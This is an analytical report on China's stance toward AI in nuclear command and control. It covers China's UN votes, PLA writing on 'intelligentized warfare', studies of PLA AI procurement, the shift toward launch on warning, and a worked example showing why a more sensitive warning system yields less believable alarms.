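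China abstained without repeating its narrow promise on human control, while the three Western powers voted against the resolution but repeated a broader promise than any China has made. India and Pakistan both stated that humans would decide on nuclear use, and China's delegate could have done the same in a sentence. The omission may be accidental, since he had several other votes to explain in the same few minutes. He also did not object to the preamble's mention of Lima. Still, the omission is consistent with the 2025 white paper, which also leaves out the Lima sentence.

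China could have taken a more specific position in the votes on individual paragraphs, but only two were held, and it abstained on both. One was on the sixth paragraph of the preamble, which lists technical weaknesses of AI such as malfunction, intrusion, bias and hallucination, and warns that they could lead to accidental nuclear use. The other was on operative paragraph 4, the agenda item. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament group, names the United States, Britain, France and Russia as having requested votes on the resolution or its paragraphs. No state requested a separate vote on paragraph 1, so no nuclear-armed state has gone on record for or against human control over the whole command system as a proposition on its own.

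### Testing the possible reasons

China's complaint that the text overstates the risks is probably sincere, but it can't explain the abstention by itself, because governments with much the same complaint variously voted yes, voted no and abstained. Switzerland thought the preamble mixed up general computer failures with problems specific to AI and might exaggerate the danger, so it abstained on that paragraph but voted for the resolution. Australia wanted more about the opportunities of AI and also voted yes. Japan and India abstained because they found the text unbalanced, and the three Western powers voted no. If China had objected only to the list of technical faults, it could have abstained on that paragraph and voted for the resolution, as Switzerland did.

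China may also have complained because it wants to keep its options open. It is modernizing its early warning and command systems, and endorsing a text that treats AI in those systems mainly as a hazard would be awkward. India made a similar point openly when it warned against stigmatizing a technology. China's delegate did not claim any benefits for AI in nuclear command, so this motive remains a guess in China's case.

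Secrecy is a better-supported explanation, since the delegate raised it himself. It also fits China's vote that week against Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament, which includes paragraphs on transparency. In explaining that vote, China's delegate rejected uniform standards of openness. He argued that states differ in the size of their forces, their nuclear policies and their security, and that each should decide voluntarily what to disclose. Secrecy also makes military sense, because an adversary who knew how orders travel from Beijing to the missile brigades would know what to jam or destroy.

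But Mexico asked for very little disclosure in its text. Reporting would be voluntary and "without prejudice to national security". The Assembly mainly wanted states to publish their policies, the kind of openness endorsed in the white paper. China could have met much of the request by publishing a page that revealed nothing about its equipment.

It is more plausible that China worried such a page would lead to further questions. The Assembly asks states to affirm human control and also to "operationalize" it, and a government that claims to have done so can expect to be asked how. China's abstention on paragraph 4, which only kept the subject on the agenda, supports this reading. Pakistan voted for that paragraph despite having its own complaint about secrecy.

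China may also have objected to the scope of paragraph 1, but the evidence for this comes from outside the committee debate. Its delegate did not argue that humans should control only the final decision, and the two paragraphs on which China abstained in separate votes do not set the scope. However, China accepted the short Lima sentence after showing no interest in a broader American proposal in 2023, and it has acted similarly at the international summits on military AI.

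The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain. At The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other governments in a general call to action that contained no commitment on nuclear command. The "blueprint for action" issued at Seoul in September 2024 included the Western formula on human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. Two months later, Xi agreed to the narrower sentence in Lima.

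That sequence fits a government willing to promise human control over the decision and nothing more. It doesn't prove this was China's position, because the Seoul document covered many other subjects and China could have objected to any of them. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country joined the declaration at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation and presented China's idea of "human-centered" military AI. China still explains its views at these meetings, but it has endorsed less since 2023. The U.S. refusal also shows that a state can stay out of such a declaration and still hold to the wide formula on nuclear weapons, which the United States had held to in the First Committee three months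 earlier.

The scope of a promise is hard to separate from secrecy, because the more parts of a command system it covers, the more outsiders will want to know about that system. A promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons needs no explanation of radars, software or communications links.

The argument that nuclear-armed states are too different for a common rule is weaker as a separate reason. China made this argument about transparency, in opposing Japan's text. Its delegate spoke only of "legitimate concerns" about Mexico's text, while Pakistan complained that it failed to allow for different practices in sharing information about command systems. Differences between arsenals might justify different levels of disclosure, but it is much harder to see why a state with fewer warheads should need less human control over them.

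China may also have abstained because it thought the resolution addressed the wrong danger, though nothing links this view directly to the vote. Chinese diplomats regularly argue that the first step in reducing nuclear risk is for other states to give up the option of using nuclear weapons first, and in July 2024 China proposed a treaty on this among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. However, the delegate did not mention first use when explaining the vote, or object that Mexico had left it out of the resolution.

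The record gives little support to the last possible explanation, that China wanted to avoid a split with Russia. China did split from Russia on this resolution, and on the same afternoon it voted to set up an expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, which Russia and the United States both opposed. China and Russia also argued differently. Russia's delegate called Mexico's initiative premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and wanted any discussion to take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. China did not adopt the point about definitions, although its complaint about the concerns of nuclear-weapon states was a milder version of Russia's second point. At most, abstaining spared China from being the only nuclear-armed state to vote yes.

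China was willing to vote against a popular disarmament text, and did so that same day on the resolution on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 121 states supported. But Mexico's resolution cites China's own promise, and many of its supporters were developing countries that China likes to present itself as speaking for. Abstaining did much less diplomatic damage than voting no would have, and it left China free to praise the aim without accepting the paragraphs.

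### Where China is willing to discuss it

China has no general objection to the United Nations discussing military AI. On 1 December the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the states that voted against it or abstained. Russia and the United States voted against. China is not named, so it either voted yes or did not vote. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate had objected that the text promoted an exclusively Western approach and exaggerated the risks. He also doubted the value of its main practical proposal, an informal exchange of views in Geneva.

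China spoke on the opening day of that exchange, held on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, which suggests that China wants to regulate it rather than ban it outright. He wanted the UN to play "an appropriate role" and called for a framework based on consensus. According to Fudan University's summary of the speech, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he also asked that "all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times".

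"At all times" sounds firmer than the white paper's version of the same sentence, and it would be hard to reconcile with a weapon that people cannot recall or switch off once it is running. But "relevant" is still undefined, and the summary does not mention nuclear command. Half a year after the vote on Resolution 80/23, China was asking for human control over weapons in language broad enough to include nuclear missiles, but it had still not applied that language to the systems that warn of an attack and carry the order to launch.

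If China's concern is that outsiders are discussing sensitive systems, the natural place to discuss them is the group of five recognized nuclear-weapon states, often called the P5. The United States, Britain and France have shared their formula since 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. If Lima was China's answer, it came six months later, in shorter form and to the United States alone. No joint commitment by all five on AI in nuclear command is publicly known. That makes it harder to believe that China objected only to the forum, since a smaller and more discreet one was available.

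The Assembly also wanted governments to work on human control at meetings of treaty parties. The first big opportunity was the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which all five belong, but it ended on 22 May without consensus. Any wording on AI in its drafts therefore has no standing as an agreed text, and the conference did not settle whether China would accept by consensus what it had declined to vote for.

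RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from a Singapore research school, argues that the General Assembly resolution's main achievement is a platform for continuing talks about the human role in these systems. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, is more doubtful because of great-power rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The platform depends on paragraph 4, which China would not support. That paragraph put the subject on the provisional agenda for the session that opened in September 2026, but it is unclear whether a new text reached a vote that autumn. A separate vote on paragraph 1 would reveal the most about China's reasons. If China voted for human control over the whole command system and abstained only on the reporting, secrecy would explain most of its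 position. If it abstained on the demand for human control, its objection to the scope of that demand would no longer be an inference.

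## Intelligentized warfare in Chinese military writing, and what it says about nuclear forces

Intelligentized warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is the Chinese military's name for the kind of war it expects to fight next, in which AI helps to find targets, advise commanders and control weapons. Nearly all the Chinese writing on it concerns conventional war. Nuclear forces come up much less often, usually because American AI might threaten them or because AI might help China's missiles get past enemy defences. None of the Chinese texts discussed here proposes letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch, but they are generally enthusiastic about automation and rarely explain where it should stop.

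### The third stage of modernization

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the main part of China's armed forces, describes its modernization in three stages. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Stokes (2024) explains that mechanization means fielding modern equipment, informatization means linking it through networks, and intelligentization means adding AI, quantum computing and big data. A truck that carries and fires a missile belongs to the first stage, the data link that sends it a target belongs to the second, and software that selects which of forty trucks should fire belongs to the third.

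Chinese authors usually use "intelligentized warfare" to mean more than the use of AI in war. A common definition covers fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace and in people's minds, with intelligent weapons that share data over networks. Nuclear forces could fit this definition, but it doesn't single them out.

The idea entered official policy within a few years. Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization at the 2017 Party congress. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" but acknowledged that the PLA had not yet finished mechanizing. In 2020 the leadership stopped treating mechanization, informatization and intelligentization as sequential stages. Stokes reports that its new goal was to "accelerate the integrated development" of all three by 2027, the PLA's centenary. Under this policy, China can start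 adding AI to its nuclear forces' warning satellites and communications links before it finishes building them.

Later Party documents mention nuclear deterrence and AI close together without connecting them. In his report to the 2022 congress, quoted by Yuan, Xi called for a powerful "strategic deterrence force system", a term that includes nuclear weapons, and, as a separate task, for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan repeat the three-part formula and again list the two kinds of force separately. Neither document can easily be read as an order to put AI in the nuclear forces, though neither rules it out.

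Chinese analysts hope that AI will let the PLA "overtake on the curve". The PLA is behind the United States in many established technologies, but a new one could let it catch up without matching every earlier American investment. Yuan judges that China has not overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap quickly. Xi remains interested in the subject. In July 2026 he chaired a meeting on the military uses of AI, according to Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*.

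### The argument for deciding faster

The central claim in this literature is that the side that decides faster will win. Chinese writers often rely on the OODA loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, in which a fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts, and then starts again. A side that completes the loop sooner changes the situation while the other side is still reacting to the old one. Li Teng and colleagues, in a March 2026 article in *Command Control & Simulation* that Yuan cites, analyse how AI could speed up the loop. Yuan describes the result as intelligent sensing, judgement, decision-making and action, so AI has a part in every step, including the decision.

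The PLA also has a more specific use for speed. Its theorists expect to win by paralysing the enemy's sensors, communications and command posts, and they want AI to find the weak points and guide strikes against them. Speed helps because a missile aimed at where a ship was an hour ago will probably miss.

In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Army Command College in Nanjing, wrote in *PLA Daily* about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for the human brain and commanders have to leave most decisions to machines. He was writing about combat in general, not nuclear forces specifically, and his view is extreme even in that context.

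The argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons, at least given China's declared policy. China has promised to use them only in retaliation, and most of the targets it would retaliate against cannot move. Retaliating hours later could do much the same damage, as long as enough missiles, leaders and communications links survive. Survival therefore matters most. Speed becomes important if China wants to launch before incoming warheads land, an option that Chinese military texts have discussed since before the current interest in AI.

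When PLA researchers write about speed in nuclear decisions, they often mean the United States. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, warn that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The warning comes from a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, which Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. The summary does not explain how the researchers arrived at the number, but their prediction is still useful evidence of what worries people at the academy. A researcher who believed it could argue that China must become faster too, or that China should make its missiles harder to destroy so that it doesn't have to.

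### What the strategy textbooks cover

*The Science of Military Strategy* is the PLA text that foreign analysts quote most, but two institutions publish books under that title. The Academy of Military Science produced the 2013 edition, and the National Defense University, which trains senior officers, produced the 2017 and 2020 editions. Differences between the 2013 edition and the later ones may therefore reflect the change of institution as much as any shift in policy.

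The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* deals mainly with informatized war and says little about AI. Its discussion of nuclear forces focuses on surviving a first strike and retaliating on orders from the top. The National Defense University's 2020 edition has a separate section on intelligentized warfare, which describes AI as a new field of military competition. It discusses nuclear posture and deterrence elsewhere, and Saalman found little detail there on command.

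The 2020 edition states that AI will transform command and, separately, that nuclear retaliation is a matter for the highest leadership. It leaves open whether AI will also transform command over nuclear retaliation. The omission may be deliberate, since a published textbook is not a suitable place to describe how a nuclear command post works.

Specialist journals go further. Yuan cites a 2020 article in *Cruise Missiles* by Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors on what AI will do to nuclear weapons, and a 2022 article in *National Defense Technology* by Han Hongtao on possible uses of AI in "nuclear combat systems". From this literature Yuan draws three places where AI and nuclear forces could meet:

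- nuclear command itself, including warning and advice to leaders;
- weapons that AI makes more autonomous or more capable;
- conventional systems that use AI and share sensors, platforms or communications with the nuclear forces.

The third is easy to overlook, but China's own arrangements make it a real possibility. Research for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, as Saalman summarizes it, suggests that joint theatre command posts, the regional headquarters that would run a conventional war, collect, analyse and distribute the data from China's warning sensors. A launch order would probably bypass these posts, but the information used to decide on a launch might pass through them. If the PLA installed AI there to track aircraft and conventional missiles, the same software could affect the information that reaches the leadership in a nuclear crisis, even though nobody had decided to put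 AI into nuclear command.

### Fast machines and a Party that wants control

Military theorists who want decisions made in seconds are asking for something the Party's institutions in the PLA were not designed to do. A commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a Party committee in each unit makes major decisions collectively. This arrangement is meant to keep the army loyal, but it slows decisions.

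AI also appeals to the Party because the leadership has long doubted its officers' judgement. A well-known PLA slogan, the "five incapables", refers to some commanders' inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, find that the PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to make up for such weaknesses. It could also increase central control. One system the PLA asked for would let operators control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles, which would leave less for junior officers to decide.

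So the tension is partly about which humans lose influence. China's leaders may welcome a program that takes decisions away from a brigade commander, as long as they set its goals and can stop it, but they would be less likely to accept one that took decisions away from the Central Military Commission.

Chinese military authors commonly resolve this with a formula in which humans decide and machines execute. In the simplest version, the commander sets the aim, the machine works out options and predicts their results, the commander picks one, and the machine assigns tasks and adjusts them as the fight develops. This seems workable for planning an offensive over several days. It is harder to apply to a missile defence battery that has twenty seconds to fire, because the human can realistically decide only in advance, by setting the conditions under which the machine may shoot.

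The formula suits nuclear forces better in one way, because leaders deciding on a retaliatory strike could take much more time than a battery commander has. It is also consistent with Xi's promise to Biden in Lima. But neither covers the judgement of whether an attack is under way, and AI contributes to that judgement in the version of the OODA loop that Yuan describes.

"Execute" is also ambiguous. It could mean passing on an order unchanged, or choosing the timing, route and target needed to carry it out. In a conventional battle, commanders may want machines to make these choices. Letting them do so in a nuclear strike would raise the same question about target selection as the Lima wording. Everyone probably understands nuclear weapons to be an exception, given how strictly China controls them. If so, China's restraint comes from its nuclear tradition, and the theory of intelligentized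 warfare adds little to it.

### What the PLA is trying to buy, and what its researchers publish

The PLA's procurement notices offer a check on this theory, because asking companies for bids goes a step further than writing articles. Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of documents, and had the model translate them. They then read a large share by hand, checking the Chinese originals of those that concerned command, intelligence and targeting.

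The figure of 9,000 includes any request that supports the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, so it covers virtual reality, data management and smart manufacturing. The researchers did not count requests by technique or military task, because many documents are vague and others cover several tasks at once. As a result, readers cannot calculate from the study what share of the PLA's AI buying concerns missiles, let alone nuclear missiles. Other researchers cannot easily check the individual requests either, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them one by one.

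Even so, the requests are specific. For strategic command, the PLA wanted software that would collect news, social media and business data from around the world and predict political tensions and unrest. For targeting, it mostly wanted help finding, identifying and tracking objects, especially ships and submarines. Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests the projects were experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

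The requests closest to the work of the Rocket Force concern missile guidance. One set was for technology to help missiles tell a target from the clutter around it, and another involved drones that would mark a target with a laser. These are mainly conventional needs, since a nuclear warhead aimed at a city or a large base can miss by a distance that would make a conventional one useless. None of the command and targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues describe is identified as being for nuclear forces. This could mean that the PLA was not buying AI for those forces, or that it was doing so in secret, because the study covers only unclassified documents.

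The software for predicting world events may matter more. It is meant to inform strategic decisions, and in a crisis its forecasts would go to the same leaders who decide on nuclear use. If it rated an American attack as likely, they might interpret an ambiguous radar signal differently. Probasco and colleagues have a similar worry, that Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals to Beijing if a machine interprets those signals first.

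CSET has also studied contracts, which show that the PLA found a supplier, whereas a request shows only that someone in the PLA wanted something. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, and Saalman takes several of her examples from them. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) developed the sorting method that the later study used, and found that the PLA now draws on a range of AI suppliers beyond its traditional state-owned arms makers. Neither a request nor a contract shows that a product worked or that any unit uses it.

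Technical papers and industry reports come closer to nuclear forces, but they are further from use. Among the leads that Saalman collects are these:

- The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began work around 2015 on recognizing targets with deep learning and on combining data from several radars.
- The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the path of hypersonic glide vehicles.
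- The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads, publishes on neural networks for imaging clouds of particles and on deep learning for simulating debris from very fast collisions.

The second would be directly useful for warning of an attack, if it works outside a laboratory. The third concerns the physics of materials and explosions and has no evident link to command. Saalman also reports that China's submarine-launched missiles do not feature in the country's discussions of AI.

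The summary of her study claims more than her evidence supports. There she writes that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability in the DF-26 missile. In the body she writes only that AI "has the potential to" improve guidance in China's missiles and that pattern recognition would help the DF-26 hit moving ships, which her evidence does support.

Some of the Chinese studies in the New York Times review cover how AI could help the Rocket Force's hypersonic and ballistic missiles evade defences, Noude writes. Chinese nuclear planners have long worried about getting past American missile defences, so AI could plausibly enter the nuclear forces here first. This use would not involve AI in the launch decision. But Noude points out that the review contains fears and forecasts and no official Chinese statement.

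| Evidence | Sample | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 unclassified requests, 2023–24 | What parts of the PLA wanted to buy |
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | Nearly 350 contracts, 2020 | That a buyer found a supplier |
| New York Times review | More than 100 recent Chinese studies, civilian and military | What researchers are working on and worrying about |
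| Saalman | Official, technical, media and industry reports, with no fixed sample | Which systems deserve a closer look |

All four are consistent with a military that is experimenting with AI almost everywhere, but none documents an AI system in service in a nuclear command post or on a nuclear missile.

### Officers' doubts, and the security minister's

PLA authors are less confident about AI than their slogans suggest. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick, who later co-wrote the procurement study, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. He found Chinese defence experts warning that technical problems could keep the PLA from getting the advantages it hopes for.

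A lack of data is the most basic of these problems. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat experience to train its systems on and must supplement it with exercises and simulations. Efforts to get around this are at an early stage. Saalman describes how researchers in the PLA's Strategic Support Force, since disbanded, connected an experimental military AI to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. Chatbots learn from human writing, which may be poor preparation for a crisis. Studies outside China have found that language models tend to escalate simulated conflicts, possibly because their training texts contain more about how wars grow than about how they are avoided.

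Enemies can also corrupt the data. In 2026 two Chinese military institutes published an analysis of how AI could amplify false information, according to Noude. A forged report may fool a human analyst once, but a system that merges many sources could spread the error into every assessment that draws on them. This would be especially dangerous in nuclear warning, because leaders would have little time to trace a mistake to its origin.

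Chinese analysts surveyed by Yuan question whether commanders could trust a system whose workings they cannot see, which they call the "black box" problem. In their view, a commander may not know why his own system recommends an attack, and neither side can predict what the other's system will do. They also discuss whether an AI system could become a single point of failure, so that one fault would disable everything that depends on it.

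These doubts do not amount to opposition. The usual remedy in this kind of literature is better data and more testing, and there is no sign in the procurement notices that doubts have slowed the PLA's experiments.

The most senior Chinese official to describe the dangers of AI at length in 2026 was a civilian, Chen Yixin. He heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's foreign intelligence and its secret police. In April he wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, that military AI was becoming a main front in the technological rivalry between great powers, as MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports. In September he published a longer article on AI security in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator.

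The first of six risks Chen listed in September is that AI is "directly threatening our political security", because hostile forces can use it to produce rumours and political agitation cheaply. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. He expects a phase of "AI versus AI" in cyberspace, with both attack and defence fully automated.

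Chen wants China to keep the initiative in developing AI as well as in governing it. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presents his article as a call to set up a comprehensive risk control system quickly, because the technology is developing faster than the law. The article is good evidence that a very senior official can see AI as a grave danger and still want more of it. Because Chen does not command the armed forces, it is weak evidence of how the Rocket Force thinks about AI.

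His warning about cyberattacks bears most directly on nuclear forces. A program that finds flaws quickly could find them in a nuclear command network, and the victim might not know who sent it, or whether anyone did. In the same month, American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue urged both governments to prepare for such a case. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their fear that Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

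## Early warning, launch before impact, and the no-first-use pledge

For most of its nuclear history, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then strike back, which specialists call riding out the attack. It is now acquiring the means to launch its missiles while the attacker's are still in flight. The Chinese term for this is early warning counterstrike (*yujing fanji*), and Americans usually call it launch on warning. China's leaders would have to rely on sensors and software to judge whether an attack was real, without the proof that nuclear explosions would have given them under the old plan. They would also be launching before any nuclear weapon had gone off, which is in tension with China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

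### What China has built

A country that plans to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating needs very little warning. Zhang quotes Mao telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. If so few weapons could do that, China needed only a handful of missiles to survive a first strike, and its leaders did not have to fire them quickly. Cheng (2025) writes in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* that traditional Chinese thinking considered early warning unnecessary for a force able to survive and retaliate. Cheng, who wrote the study at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, concludes that China is now probably adopting early warning counterstrike.

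The satellites are the newest part of the system. They belong to a series called Tongxin Jishu Shiyan ("communications technology test"), also known as Huoyan ("fire eye"). They probably carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and they sit in geosynchronous orbit, which lets them keep the same side of the Earth in view. The Pentagon counts five, including two that China launched in 2024 and early 2025, while Cheng counts three. China says they are telecommunications satellites but has published very little about them.

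China has large ground-based phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. Cheng lists sites in Xinjiang, Gansu, Heilongjiang, Zhejiang and Shandong. The Strategic Support Force ran them until China dissolved it in 2024. Cheng thinks this change probably brought the warning system more closely under the Central Military Commission.

The desert silos would give China missiles it could fire on short notice. The Pentagon believes more than 100 of the silos hold DF-31-class missiles. Its most recent annual report on China's military, from December 2025, describes these missiles as "very likely intended" for early warning counterstrike, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang 2026) notes that the report also revealed that China had launched several intercontinental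 missiles in "quick succession" in December 2024. A country that plans to launch before impact needs this ability because it must fire from many silos within minutes.

Rocket Force troops have practised something similar. Kristensen and colleagues describe a November 2021 exercise in which a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. The Chinese report did not specify whether the unit was nuclear or conventional, so the exercise is only suggestive evidence about nuclear units.

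In October 2019 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was helping China with a missile attack warning system. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, lists this help as one sign that China is moving toward early warning counterstrike. It is not publicly clear how much of the present system depends on Russian equipment, software or advice.

The Chinese government has not confirmed that it is adopting the posture. The 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities that China is improving. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds that this is close to the American claim but does not confirm it. China had already given priority to strategic early warning and rapid response in a 2015 defence white paper, so the satellites and silos are better evidence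 of change than the wording.

Even so, Kristensen and colleagues point out that China could want warning data for missile defence, or to disperse its forces in a crisis, and that it could keep its present strategy even with many new silos. US intelligence reportedly found in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that would not open properly, and satellite pictures from that spring show what look like repairs. While nearly all the warheads remain in storage, most of the force could launch on warning only after the Commission had ordered troops to fit them to the missiles, presumably in a crisis.

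### How many minutes are left

According to the Pentagon, China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Nobody outside China can check these figures.

An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly from the American Midwest to China. A missile from a submarine in the western Pacific might take 10 to 15. The table below subtracts four minutes for the alert and another five to send the order, launch the missiles and get them clear of the area. The five-minute figure is an illustrative guess, since China has not published its launch times.

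| Incoming missile | Flight time | Alert | Order and launch | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental, from the United States | 30 min | 4 min | 5 min | 21 min |
| Submarine-launched, from farther away | 15 min | 4 min | 5 min | 6 min |
| Submarine-launched, from close by | 10 min | 4 min | 5 min | 1 min |

In the time shown in the last column, officers have to work out what the satellite has detected, find Xi Jinping or whoever is to decide, and explain it to him. Cheng cites an estimate by Hans Kristensen that a Chinese early warning counterstrike would allow only "a couple of minutes of deliberation", close to the table's figure for a submarine attack.

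Waiting for ground radar to confirm an attack would also use up much of the longer interval. The Pentagon thinks China's radars can probably detect incoming missiles thousands of kilometres away. A missile that covers 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes averages about 330 kilometres a minute, so a radar with a range of 4,000 kilometres would detect it about 12 minutes before impact. After the five minutes needed to order and carry out a launch, the leadership would have seven minutes left instead of 21. A radar that detected the missile earlier would leave more time.

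The short warning time makes AI attractive because it could reduce the time officers spend sorting and interpreting data. A 2025 analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, concludes that China's move toward launch on warning strengthens its reasons for using AI to process warning data. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that the reverse could also happen, with a state afraid of falling behind in AI adopting launch on warning to protect its ability to retaliate.

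### The error Chinese analysts fear

American discussion of nuclear accidents is mostly about false alarms (false positives). Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy and argued that the writers worried more about missed attacks (false negatives).

China's traditional posture gives some grounds for that worry. When a country keeps its warheads in storage and plans to wait for impact, a false alarm causes some disruption, but a missed attack could destroy much of a small arsenal. Its engineers therefore have reason to care more about detecting every attack than about avoiding false alarms. Once China has armed missiles ready to launch within minutes, a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and engineers who kept the old priority would be tuning the system for the wrong posture.

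Saalman called her review preliminary, and the writings she reviewed came from a wide range of institutions, including an armoured forces academy and a fibre optics laboratory. An engineer who wants a sensor to miss fewer tanks is not necessarily expressing a view about nuclear war. Her finding is therefore good evidence of a habit among Chinese technical authors but weaker evidence of the Rocket Force's views.

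Later evidence partly supports her. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) finds very little on false alarms in the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which stresses rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert. It also reports, citing a November 2025 study from the US National Defense University, that a director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. It isn't clear who gave the praise, what the measures were, or whether they protected nuclear weapons, so this is only a hint that speed counts for more than caution.

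Chinese engineers do study false alarms, however. In 2019 and 2020 researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy published papers on what causes them in infrared warning satellites and how to suppress them. In 2021 three other Chinese researchers proposed combining several scans before declaring a detection, so that a single flash of noise would not set off the system. Richter and Tom conclude that the PLA prefers technical remedies like these to political or procedural safeguards that would slow it down.

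Some Chinese scholars hope that AI will reduce both kinds of error. In a 2022 article cited in Saalman's later survey, an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce the chance of misjudgement. Others expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. But Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, worries that because AI is opaque, people would not know whether to trust it in nuclear control systems during an emergency.

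### Why a more sensitive detector can be less believable

A better detector can both miss fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms, as the optimists say. But with any particular detector, engineers still have to trade one kind of error against the other. If they lower the score at which it raises an alarm, or train it with a heavier penalty for missed attacks than for false alarms, it will catch more real attacks but also raise more false alarms.

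When attacks are very rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make a warning system unreliable. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a million. Over the long run, real and false alarms would be almost equally common, so an alarm would have about a 50% chance of being real.

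Now suppose that engineers tune the system to detect 99.9% of attacks, and that this raises its false alarms to one day in 100,000. With *p* for the daily chance of an attack, *d* for the share of attacks detected and *f* for the daily chance of a false alarm when there is no attack, the chance that an alarm is real is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For the more sensitive system this is 0.000000999 divided by about 0.000011, or roughly 9%.

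| Illustrative figures | Balanced tuning | Tuned not to miss an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks detected | 99% | 99.9% |
| False alarms | One day in 1,000,000 | One day in 100,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 50% | About 9% |
| Chance of a false alarm within 30 years | About 1% | About 10% |

The sensitive system misses only one attack in 1,000 instead of one in 100, but it produces about 1,000 extra false alarms for every extra attack it catches. That trade may well be sensible if officers respond to an alarm by checking other sensors and waking the leadership, but it almost certainly isn't if they have six minutes to launch. A leader who hears that the system is "99.9% accurate" may also take an alarm as near proof of an attack, even though ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

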